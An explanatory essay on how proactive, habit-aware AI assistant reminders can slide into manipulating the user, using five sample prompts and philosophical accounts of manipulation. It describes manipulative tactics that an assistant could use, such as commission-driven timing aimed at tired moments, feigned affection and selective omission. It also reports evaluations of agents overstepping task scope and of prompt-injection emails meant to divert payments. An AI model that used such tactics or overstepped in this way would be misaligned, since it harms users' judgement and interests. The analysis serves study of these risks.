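# When a helpful AI reminder becomes manipulation of the user

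## What a habit-aware reminder is and how an assistant decides to send one

A proactive prompt is a reminder, suggestion or warning that an AI assistant sends when its user has not asked for it at that moment. The prompt is habit-aware if its content or timing depends on patterns the assistant has inferred from the user's past behaviour, such as which days she runs or what she orders for dinner after working late. Alarm clocks and calendar alerts have long provided simple reminders. The assistants of 2026 can also read a user's mail, calendar and past conversations, identify an occasion for a prompt, and write a message to suit her.

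Many of these messages are useful. Someone who means to exercise but keeps forgetting may be glad of a reminder on an afternoon when it isn't raining. But the knowledge that makes a reminder timely also lets the sender reach someone when she is tired or lonely, or at times when she seldom refuses. Philosophers, legislators and developers disagree about where such help becomes manipulation.

### The assistants in use in December 2026

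On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which it described in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". A dot operates inside ChatGPT and keeps working between conversations. Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) that a dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and to individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

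OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives several examples in which a dot starts work without being asked. In one, it notices an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In the 28 October entry of its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI announced that dots would text users "proactively" with updates that might be relevant to them, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States.

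The idea is at least a year older than dots. In September 2025 OpenAI released Pulse, a ChatGPT feature meant to help people who would not think to ask or would not know how. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) warned that not everyone would want a chatbot that speaks first or draws on its memory of past chats.

Meta released its own assistant, Muse, on 8 September 2026, free and at first only in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Once someone has shared a goal, Muse helps draw up a plan and then "advances the work on its own", according to Meta, as quoted in Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). To do this, it can open a browser, fill in forms or negotiate. Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (2026) reports that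 Muse takes context from the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles and can handle purchases inside the conversation.

Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, as Constantin reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions instead, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. A company that takes a cut of transactions earns more when its assistant's users buy more, so the assistant's suggestions to buy deserve a closer look.

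Siegler (2026) argues in *Profoundly Proactive* that unprompted messages separate this generation of assistants from Siri and Alexa. Siegler, an investor and blogger who had tried Muse and dots, describes software that monitors the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list and decides what to nudge them about. It sometimes proposes an action that it would take with the user's permission. A typical ping reminds him to answer a message by the deadline stated in it. He also sees commercial value in the pings, because people often try one task, run out of ideas and stop using the assistant, and a ping brings them back. The start-up Instinct pinged its users from the beginning to show them what it could do, and Anthropic is responding with an assistant called Duet.

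OpenAI says in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that it wants to "keep important decisions in your hands". How much a dot may do without permission depends on the kind of action. When a dot starts research on its own initiative, it uses read-only tools, so it can't change anything. Users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and a few tasks, such as changing a password, are always left to the user. Keverenge reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) that American Plus and Pro subscribers approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

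Some approvals last longer than a single action. When a user lets a dot sign in to a website with a saved password, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) advises people to consider this before they agree. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" setting. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, this setting lets future supported actions go ahead without asking the user each time, though the company's safety protections still apply.

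The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of these limits in an appendix. Dots follow a confirmation policy that OpenAI wrote for assistants that act unasked, and a second model reviews certain actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In one evaluation of 49 tasks, the testers changed the permissions or the scope of the work partway through. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. They did less well at keeping tasks separate. When the limits changed from task to task without notice, the testers flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information into an unrelated task, in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. In another evaluation, which had 151 tasks, the testers sent dots misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or improper actions, and recorded no misaligned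 behaviour.

Nearly all of this concerns what an assistant does to accounts, files and money, with much less attention to the messages it sends the user. She turns texting on once, and after that the dot texts her when it finds something that may be relevant. The appendix reports on two kinds of deception, one in coding work and the other a failure to admit that a search tool was unavailable, but it doesn't measure whether an unrequested suggestion steers the user well or badly.

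An approval step cannot fill that gap, because a suggestion to buy something is meant to obtain the user's approval. In one of OpenAI's launch demonstrations, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two delivery options with prices. She picks one, and the dot waits for her approval before it orders. She can still veto the purchase, but by then the suggestion has already influenced her.

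### From data to message

A habit-aware prompt generally passes through the same stages before it reaches the user's phone, though the details differ between products. A reminder about an evening run can serve as the example.

An assistant bases these reminders on connected accounts and on memory, the facts it keeps from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user and then learns how she likes to work. By the end of October 2026, some ChatGPT users could also link their mail, calendars, bank accounts, credit reports and health information. The runner's case needs only a calendar, the exercise records from her watch, and a remark in June that she wants to run more.

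The assistant infers a habit from such records. A habit here is only a frequency, for instance that she ran on seven of the last ten Tuesdays, and it doesn't show whether she is glad of it. The same method will just as easily find that she orders takeaway on days with more than five meetings, or that she answers fastest just before midnight. Of these patterns, only the running connects with anything she has said she wants. The inference can also become outdated, for instance if she ran on Tuesdays because a friend did and that friend has moved away.

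Next, the assistant needs an occasion for the reminder, such as a date, a place, a change in the weather or an event in a connected app. Since September, ChatGPT has let supported plugins start an automation when something changes in a linked app. For the runner, the occasion is a Tuesday at half past four, with an empty calendar and no rain forecast until six. Because incoming messages can create occasions, an outsider can try to create one by sending a message. OpenAI's testers sent dots 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs, a third of them attacks meant to make the dot leak private information, forward mail or divert payments. The testers scored no attack as a success, and in the runs they inspected, the dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user.

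The assistant then weighs whether to send a reminder. If it sends one, it must also choose the wording and the timing. Older notification systems mostly used fixed sentences, but a language model can write a new one every time and fit it to the reader, in a brisk or affectionate tone, with or without a reason. It can send the message at half past four, when she still has time to plan, or at a quarter to six, when she has to decide in a hurry. Two reminders with the same facts can therefore affect her quite differently.

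The software then records whether she opens the message, acts on it, dismisses it, ignores it or turns such messages off. The response rate is the share of prompts that a user opens, accepts or acts on, and companies can collect it automatically. Finding out whether she was glad of the prompt a week later is harder because somebody has to ask her.

The record can change later prompts in two ways. Her own assistant can adjust, for example by dropping the Tuesday reminder after she has dismissed it three times. The company can also pool many users' records and change the model, or the rules for sending prompts, for everyone. One of the settings that Xcelcor tells dot users to check controls whether a dot's work is used to train OpenAI's models. How the prompts change depends on which response the company counts as a success.

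### When to interrupt

Computer scientists were studying when a program should speak up and when it should stay silent long before language models could hold a conversation. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wrote the classic paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), about software in which either the user or the program may take the next step. His test system, LookOut, examined the email a person had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked her if it was moderate, and set up the appointment for her to review if it was high.

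With only two options, sending and staying silent, the rule becomes a single comparison. Let p be the probability that the user wants the prompt. Suppose that a wanted prompt is worth 10 to her, that an unwanted one costs her 2, and that silence counts as zero. The assistant should send the prompt when

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 2

The right-hand side is 2 − 2p, so the condition becomes 12p > 2. This means p must exceed one sixth, or about 0.17. For any benefit B and cost C, the threshold is C ÷ (B + C).

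That threshold is low. At that level, five prompts in six are unwanted, but one gain of 10 offsets five annoyances of 2. If the user is giving a talk and the annoyance of an interruption rises to 10, the threshold rises to one half. If the annoyance is still 2 but the message is worth 200 because it would save her from missing a flight, the threshold falls to about 0.01. A sender that ignores the annoyance sets C to zero, which makes the threshold zero too. In practice it always sends, because there is always some chance that she wants the prompt.

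Even a careful company can end up near that point, because the annoyance falls on the user and affects the company only if she complains, mutes the messages or leaves. Siegler warns that prompts which come too often, or seem "creepy", will push people to turn the service off. The company therefore has reason to count the cost of losing a customer, but a prompt can be a considerable nuisance without driving her away. A commission can also increase the benefit to the company. If the company values the commission at another 10, its threshold drops to 2 ÷ 22, or about 0.09, although nothing has changed for the user.

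The simple rule also judges each prompt separately. If twenty occasions come up in a day and p is 0.2 for each, all of them meet the threshold, and she receives twenty messages, about sixteen of them unwanted. A better rule would treat each message as more burdensome than the last.

A harder problem is that nobody observes p. Software records what the user did with a prompt, which may not show whether she wanted it. She may dismiss a message that she is thankful for the next morning, or accept one that she soon regrets. Her endorsement on reflection is her later approval of having received the prompt, given calmly and with the relevant facts. A sender that estimates p from response rates is using them as a stand-in for that endorsement.

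### One user and five prompts

The runner from earlier works long days, has tablets to take, and has told her assistant that she wants to run more. She has connected it to her calendar, her exercise records and the app she orders dinner from. Over a few weeks, she receives these five messages.

| Prompt | Wording | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets | "You asked me to remind you at eight." | Her own request |
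| Run | "You usually run on Tuesdays. It's dry until six." | An inferred habit, the forecast, and her stated wish to run more |
| Bedtime | "It's 1 a.m. and you have a nine o'clock meeting. Perhaps stop here." | The clock and her calendar; she has never asked for advice about sleep |
| Curry | "Long day? Your usual is one tap away." | Her ordering habit, and a moment when she is tired and rarely declines; the assistant's provider earns a commission |
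| Streak | "I've missed you. Your 40-day streak ends tonight." | A count of the days in a row on which she has used the assistant |

The tablets prompt is the baseline. She chose what it would remind her of and when, and the assistant inferred nothing. It is proactive only in that it appears at eight o'clock without her asking for it at that moment.

The assistant sent the run prompt on its own initiative. The message mentions the habit it is based on, adds a fact she can check by looking out of the window, and supports her stated goal of running more. But she did not say she wanted messages about running, and on a bad Tuesday she might read the word "usually" as a reproach.

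The bedtime prompt gives its reason just as openly, and the word "perhaps" leaves the decision with her. But it advises her for her own good on a subject she never raised, and the assistant may know less than she does about why she is awake. She could be finishing her slides for the nine o'clock meeting. The assistant could write this message without knowing anything about her habits. The prompt would be habit-aware if the assistant sent it because it had learned that she tends to miss morning commitments after staying up late.

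The curry prompt contains no false statement either, and she does like the curry. It resembles OpenAI's dinner demonstration, except that it offers one option instead of two, shows no price, and involves a commission. She can't tell from the wording that the assistant picked an hour when she seldom refuses, or that its provider gains if she taps.

The streak prompt opens with the claim that the provider's software missed her, which the provider has no good grounds for making. The second sentence is true, but only because the provider decided to count the days. Neither sentence mentions anything she wanted to do with the assistant that evening.

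Suppose the assistant applies the interruption rule, using how often she accepts each prompt as its estimate of p. If she says yes to the curry eight times in ten, the expected value of sending that prompt is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. If she follows the bedtime prompt two times in ten, its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. On these invented but plausible figures, the curry prompt scores much higher than the bedtime prompt, and its score is higher because it reached her at a weak moment.

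### Persuasion, coercion, nudges and paternalism

Honest persuasion means giving a person reasons or evidence for a choice and letting her weigh them. "It's dry until six" is a small example. Coercion means forcing someone to do something, or making a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative. None of the five prompts comes close to coercion, since a person can lose a streak without being harmed.

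The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing their costs much. A common example is a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level and still sells cake further along. Offering the usual order at a single tap is a nudge by this definition, regardless of who profits from it.

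Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choices for her own good without her consent. The term describes the aim of an influence, while "nudge" describes the method, so a prompt can be one, both or neither. The bedtime prompt is arguably a mild case of both. The curry prompt is a nudge, but it isn't paternalistic if the sender times it to earn a commission. Locking her laptop at 1 a.m. to make her sleep would be paternalistic, but too forceful to count as a nudge.

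Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion and that wrongs the person's judgement. A nudge or a paternalistic prompt may or may not be manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Some say that a manipulator hides the influence from the other person or bypasses her reasoning. Others point to false emphasis, pressure, or indifference to whether she has good reasons for what she ends up doing.

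## The view that manipulation hides from the user's reasoning or goes around it

A person who is given reasons can examine and reject them. Many philosophers conclude from this that manipulation must influence people in a way they don't get to examine. The usual example is subliminal advertising. If flashing the words "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen really made people buy it, they would have acted without considering whether they were thirsty. Subliminal advertising probably never worked like that, but if it had, most people would call it manipulation.

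The view also explains why people who discover that someone manipulated them often feel "played", as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) put it in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. Nobody threatened them or took away an option, but when they look back, they find that they didn't understand why they were acting as they did, and the decision no longer seems theirs.

### Skipped, hidden or non-rational

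On the most literal version of the view, a manipulator produces behaviour with no input from the person's deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey revised in March 2026, gives hypnosis, conditioning and appeals to motives people don't know they have as further examples. Very little everyday influence is like this. The survey opens with ten familiar tactics, including nagging, guilt trips and exaggeration, and none of them bypasses deliberation completely. Neither do any of the five test prompts. The runner reads the curry message, understands it and can say no. The streak prompt might come closest, if after forty days she opens the app without thinking, but a single message is far weaker than conditioning.

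A less demanding version counts an influence as manipulative if it escapes notice. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler later described manipulation as a chain of events that has its effect only because the person is unaware of it. Susser and colleagues give the fullest definition, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. Some of her vulnerabilities are biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. Others are specific to her, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

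Susser and colleagues argue that people are open to influence all the time, mostly without complaint, because they can usually take it into account. A shopper who knows that the smell of bread makes her hungry can allow for that when she fills her basket, but she can't allow for an influence she doesn't know about. They sort nudges in the same way. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it gives people information openly. Putting fruit at eye level plausibly is, because it operates outside people's awareness and takes advantage of a bias. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

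They think manipulation mainly harms autonomy, a person's capacity to direct her own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that people can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, and that only empirical testing could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. One could accept this objection to their account of the harm and still keep the definition.

The philosopher Joseph Raz provides a third version. He wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This could mean that the manipulator introduces non-rational influences into the person's deliberation. That reading covers flattery and scaremongering, whether or not the person notices them, but it also covers much that seems innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic films about texting while driving, which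 may contain no new facts, and dressing up for an interview, which tells the employer little about how the candidate looks on other days. A defender could reply that suitable emotions are part of reasoning, but would then have to say which emotional appeals are suitable, and that is close to the question the theory was supposed to answer.

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, tries to keep the definition of manipulation from being too broad by adding the word "sufficiently". *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls an attempt to influence someone manipulative insofar as it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" her ability to reflect and deliberate. Without that word, a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree, and what matters is whether the person had a fair chance to decide for herself.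 This leaves the definition vague, which Sunstein accepts as proper.

A decade later, in *Manipulation*, the book that grew out of this work, Sunstein offers two different accounts and doubts that any single definition will cover everything. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. To demonstrate, he told the interviewer that he had worked on the book for 15 years and that, with two children and two dogs, he didn't know how he would cope if people disliked it. This appeal was completely open, so Sunstein's definition covers cases that Susser and colleagues would exclude, although "trickery" is an odd word for an open appeal.

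### What a habit-aware prompt can hide

Even when a reminder is openly worded, the user may not know what data the assistant used, what rule determined the timing, or what the message is for.

| Prompt | Data | Rule that chose the moment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | Her own request, repeated in the message | The time she set | To do what she asked |
| Run | Her past runs and the forecast, both stated | A dry Tuesday with a free afternoon, mostly stated | To help her run more, which she can easily guess |
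| Bedtime | The clock and her calendar, both stated | A late hour before an early meeting, stated | To get her to bed, plain from the wording |
| Curry | Her past orders, hinted at in "your usual" | An hour when she is tired and rarely declines, hidden | Partly to earn a commission, hidden |
| Streak | Her daily use, stated | The last evening before the count resets, stated | To keep her using the assistant, presented as affection |

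The curry prompt even mentions her long day, and she has no reason to read "Long day?" as anything but sympathy. But under the timing rule, the assistant sends the message only on long days, because she seldom refuses then. She knows she is tired, but she doesn't know that the assistant waited for her to be tired before sending it.

Suppose instead that she had asked for a curry reminder after long days, and that the provider earned nothing from it. The assistant could send the same words and hide nothing. A reviewer who read only the two messages could not tell them apart.

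Susser and colleagues worried about this use of data, which lets a company work out when to intervene as well as how. They cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at them.

Some hidden details are harmless. The prompt to go for a run depends partly on her empty calendar, which the message doesn't mention, but she would hardly object if she found out. Susser and colleagues' definition correctly excludes this case because a free afternoon isn't a vulnerability. Tiredness does count as one, at least when the sender chooses a time when she is tired because she is less likely to refuse.

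Other parts of their definition are harder to apply. Suppose the app has a page, three menus down, that explains why each suggestion arrived. A determined user could find it, but a tired user who has just been offered dinner wouldn't look. If having that page makes the influence easy to discover, a company could avoid the charge of manipulation for almost any suggestion by adding one.

The view also has difficulty with intention, because both Sunstein and Susser and colleagues count only intentional influence as manipulation. Software may have learned the curry hour from the runner's responses without any employee intending to catch her when she was tired. A defender of the view can attribute the intention to the people who decided what the software should maximize, if they had a fair idea of what it would find. If they had no idea, the defender will struggle to call the prompt manipulative,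 though its effect on the runner is the same.

### The disclosure test

If an influence is manipulative because it is hidden, revealing it should be a good way to check for manipulation. The disclosure test is whether a prompt would still work, and still be acceptable, if the sender explicitly told the user at the time why it was sending it.

For the run prompt, the full explanation might be, "You usually run on Tuesdays, your afternoon is free, it's dry until six, and in June you said you wanted to run more." This is at least as persuasive as the original. An honest curry prompt would have to add, "You've had six meetings, you hardly ever refuse on days like this, and we earn a commission if you order." The user might still order because she likes the curry, but she would have a reason to pause and might well resent the message.

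Hugh Breakey of Griffith University describes a similar "sunlight test" in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023). A practice fails the test if it can't work with the other person's understanding and consent.

The timing of the disclosure matters because she can take an influence into account only if she knows about it when she decides. A sentence in the terms of service she accepted in the spring won't help her with a decision at nine in the evening.

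The test also needs its second half, about acceptability. Sunstein imagines a cinema chain announcing that its previews will contain subliminal advertisements. Even after the announcement, the advertisements might work, and the audience could fairly object. He concludes that openness is usually necessary but isn't enough.

He also allows for exceptions. An alcoholic who is trying to quit might tell his wife to use any technique, including manipulation. The runner could similarly ask her assistant to use any trick that gets her to bed. Such a trick might fail the disclosure test at 1 a.m., but she would have agreed to it beforehand. An innocent prompt may also lose some of its effect under disclosure just because the explanation is tedious to read, so an experimenter would have to separate the effect of the explanation's length from the effect of its content.

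### Reminders and attention

The prompt about her tablets looks like a counterexample to part of this view. She already knows she takes them at eight, so the message gives her almost no information. It gives her no argument either, but it changes what she does. If every influence other than argument or evidence goes around her reasoning, then this prompt, the most innocent of the five, is manipulative.

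A defender can reply that a user can't weigh something she isn't thinking about. A reminder brings back to mind a consideration she already accepts, and she can then decide whether to act on it. This fits Sunstein's judgement that reminding someone that a bill is due isn't manipulative.

The reply shouldn't excuse everything that draws attention, though. In a footnote to *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein concedes that a true disclosure can be manipulative if it fixes people's attention on one aspect of a situation. His example is the compulsory labelling of genetically modified food, which opponents say causes alarm without an objective basis. One test case in *Manipulation* is a property company that gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly price when the costs of electricity, water and repairs are very high. The test seems to be whether the message helps the person consider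 what she herself would find relevant or crowds it out. The tablets prompt helps her consider it, but the curry prompt draws her attention to a dish she likes and the ease of ordering it, and omits the price.

Over many messages, the assistant's choice of what to mention also influences the user. Suppose a user told it that she wanted to save money, but it often reminds her about takeaways and never about her savings. Each reminder might be harmless and pass the disclosure test, but together they would push her towards spending. To detect that, someone would have to examine the reminders the assistant didn't send.

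### Manipulating someone with good reasons

Moti Gorin attacks this view more directly, denying that manipulators always bypass or subvert people's reasoning. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), he considers several increasingly broad readings of that claim and gives a counterexample to each.

In the first case, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. He relies on their reasoning rather than bypassing it, because they have to infer that he shares their values. Gorin uses another case to answer the suggestion that a manipulator must interfere with reasoning, for instance by causing panic. A doctor has no intention of giving a scarce treatment to a very old patient who wants it, so he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, when he could have said that 90% do, and she turns it down. The doctor takes advantage of a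 weakness that was already in her reasoning, without interfering with how she reasons.

Even so, the doctor has stopped her reasoning from serving her own ends, and one might think all manipulators do this. Gorin's next case is a man who stands to inherit from his cousin. The cousin believes that life would be pointless without God, so the man gives him the best available arguments for atheism, hoping the cousin will end his life. The cousin reasons carefully from his own values. One could still say that those values misled him, and that reasoning is meant to guide people to what they really have reason to do.

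Gorin challenges this broadest reading with the case of someone who plans to tell an enormous lie in two months. He prepares by giving his victim sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. The advice was good and she was right to follow it. If she later found the plan in his journal, Gorin thinks, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her the whole time. In another case, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts popular policies purely to get elected. She argues for them well, and they may even be the right policies.

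An assistant's provider could follow the same plan as the would-be liar, giving the user two months of accurate reminders about tablets and runs so that she will trust the paid suggestions that come later. The reminders would do her good, and she would have good reason to act on them. She might still feel used if she learned what they were for.

Breakey reaches a similar conclusion by studying omissions. In what he calls rational manipulation, a speaker tries to persuade a listener of something the speaker sincerely believes and thinks justified. The speaker deliberately withholds a true fact that the listener might take as evidence against that belief, because the fact could mislead the listener. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this omission.

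The bedtime prompt could meet all these conditions with a small change. Suppose the assistant knows that the nine o'clock meeting is optional but leaves this out because the user would treat it as an excuse to keep working. Every statement in the message is true, and she probably should go to bed. But she would want to base the decision on everything she considers relevant, and the assistant has deliberately kept some of that from her. Breakey adds that a belief formed this way is fragile. If she finds out that the meeting is optional, she may change her mind and trust the next message less.

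Notifications are short, and Breakey doesn't object to a persuader who has room only for the most important points. He thinks lack of room stops being an excuse when the exchange is long or repeated, because the persuader will eventually have a chance to mention the missing fact. An assistant that writes every day has many such chances. The curry prompt probably falls outside his definition, since anyone at the company is unlikely to sincerely believe she ought to order. Breakey says that arguments outside his definition may also be wrong, so the prompt isn't necessarily permissible.

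These examples are a serious problem for the view that manipulation must go around reasoning, but much less of a problem for the view that it must be hidden, because every one of them involves concealment. The politician hides his doubts and the would-be liar hides his plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield says that manipulators' methods obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable. On either account, influence can be manipulative even if the target sees it clearly, as long as its purpose is concealed from her. The two months of helpful reminders would then be manipulative, but the same reminders from a provider with no such plan would not be.

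But hidden purposes are common, and many are harmless. Sunstein points out that everyone knows a car company wants to sell cars, so its advertisements don't have to say so. Whether a motive counts as hidden depends on what the audience expects. Breakey gives the example of someone who needs a car and whose best friend sells them. The buyer may assume that friendship comes first and that the friend will be frank about the drawbacks. An assistant that looks after someone's calendar and medication, and earns its provider a commission on her dinner, is in much the same position as that friend.

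### Influence in plain sight

The hardest counterexamples to answer are tactics that nobody tries to hide. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the wish for the phone. In another of Sunstein's test cases, a father asks his adult child to visit by recalling the years he spent raising him and wondering aloud how much longer he has to live. The child knows exactly what the father is doing, yet people readily call tactics like these manipulative.

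Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator in these cases has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. They say that, strictly speaking, he succeeds in manipulating someone only if she is unaware of what he is doing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it doesn't describe the teenager. Whitfield replies that the manipulator needs only plausible deniability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this too, because nagging seems to work and to count as manipulation whether or not anyone could deny the intention behind it.

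For many users, a hidden intention is enough to explain what is wrong with the streak prompt, because "I've missed you" makes the company's wish to keep a customer look like affection. But suppose the runner knows that software doesn't miss people and that the company counts the days to bring her back. She opens the app anyway, because losing a 40-day streak would bother her. The prompt works even under full disclosure, so it passes the first half of the test. If it is still unacceptable, concealment can't be the reason.

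Sunstein could say that the message doesn't sufficiently engage her reflection, but she has reflected on it and thinks the streak is silly. Philosophers who regard manipulation as a kind of pressure can explain the case more simply by saying that the company has made it unpleasant for her to say no.

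## Three rival views: false emphasis, pressure and indifference to reasons

The runner who opens the app to save her 40-day streak may know exactly what the company is doing, but some philosophers think the company may still have manipulated her. In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle (1996) observes that a person can know that someone is tempting her or playing on her emotions and still give in. For Noggle, manipulation depends on whether the influencer is trying to lead her astray.

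### False emphasis

Noggle compares a manipulator to someone operating levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true. A person should most want to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation, so if a friend has to cancel a picnic, sadness is appropriate but anger isn't. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

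Reminders mostly work on attention, and Noggle has an ideal for that too. A person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. Someone can lead her away from this ideal using only true statements, by bringing up what is irrelevant or leaving out what is relevant. In Noggle's example, Jill fears that her employer is considering lay-offs. She and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds her of her job so that she will be too anxious to resist his choice. Jack manipulates her by drawing her attention to her job when it has nothing to do with the decision, even though he tells her nothing false or new.

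The tablets prompt does the opposite by drawing the runner's attention to a true fact when it is relevant. The curry prompt is less clear. If she has to eat something, her usual order is relevant, but so are the price and the food already in her fridge, which the message leaves out. If she has also decided to cook more often, a message timed for when her resolve is weakest is what Noggle calls temptation. It is meant to make her want the curry more than her own judgement supports.

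Noggle later restated the idea in terms of proportion, in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018). A nudge may highlight something true and important, but it is manipulative if it makes a fact more prominent than its importance to the decision warrants. By this standard, the bedtime prompt can reasonably mention the nine o'clock meeting once, but a flashing countdown of the hours of sleep she has left before it would probably be out of proportion.

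The account also allows appeals to emotion. According to Noggle, someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating the listener. Even if the speaker offers no argument, he is moving the listener's emotion towards its ideal. An assistant can therefore write warmly or urgently when the occasion calls for it. "I've missed you" is different, because no one missed the runner, and the message invites her to feel guilt or affection as though someone had.

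Other philosophers have proposed similar accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups together as trickery. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Anne Barnhill requires that the manipulated person fall short of the ideals in ways that typically, or probably in the present case, don't serve her interests. Suppose the assistant exaggerates to get the runner to bed, for instance by telling her that one short night will ruin her whole week. Mills and Noggle would call that manipulation if the sender knew the claim was exaggerated. On Barnhill's wording, it depends on whether such exaggerations usually serve the people who believe them.

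### Whose standard of relevance?

An account of false emphasis needs a standard for how much emphasis is right. Noggle doubts that anyone can supply an objective one, because there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant to a situation or how angry someone should be. He instead uses the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the other person. One reason is that lying also depends on what the speaker believes. A man who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Another reason is that, under this standard, the influencer can always tell whether he is breaking the rule against manipulation, which would be of little use to him if he couldn't.

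By this standard, no one who is sincere is manipulating. A racist who spreads fears that he considers justified isn't manipulating his listeners, though Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse. An advertiser who believes his own advertisements isn't manipulating anyone, just as a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The result is harder to accept in a case of Barnhill's that Michael Klenk (2021) quotes in *(Online) manipulation*. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He thinks it appropriate for her to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standard he has led her to the right emotion, but most people would still call this a manipulative guilt trip.

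Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the father is manipulative if the guilt he provokes really is excessive. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulative" inconsistently, sometimes applying one standard and sometimes the other.

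With a language model the choice matters more, because the influencer's standard requires a fact about what the model believes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into AI "scheming", makes a similar point about deception. A deceiver must mislead someone while knowing the truth, and researchers who can't establish both should be cautious about using the word. To call a model manipulative under Noggle's rule, they would have to show that it represented the streak as unimportant to the runner and set out to make it seem important. But a model might rate the streak as trivial when asked one way and as meaningful when asked another, in which case it would have no settled view for the message to depart from.

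Partial confidence causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance of dry weather until six and the assistant writes, "It's dry until six." A person who wrote that to get her to go out would be overstating what he believed. With a model, an investigator would first have to find out whether it had taken the 60% into account. A reviewer applying an objective standard needs only to compare the message with the forecast to see that it is too confident. The objective standard is therefore easier to apply to claims about the weather, though not to the question of what deserves a tired person's attention at nine in the evening.

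Noggle also considers judging influence by the target's own view of what is ideal for her. He rejects this partly because an influencer may not know what that view is. The objection is weaker against an assistant that remembers her saying in June that she wanted to run more. It can compare a reminder with her stated priorities and ask about any others. But her stated priorities may be out of date, and she has probably never told anyone how much a 40-day streak matters to her.

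### Pressure short of coercion

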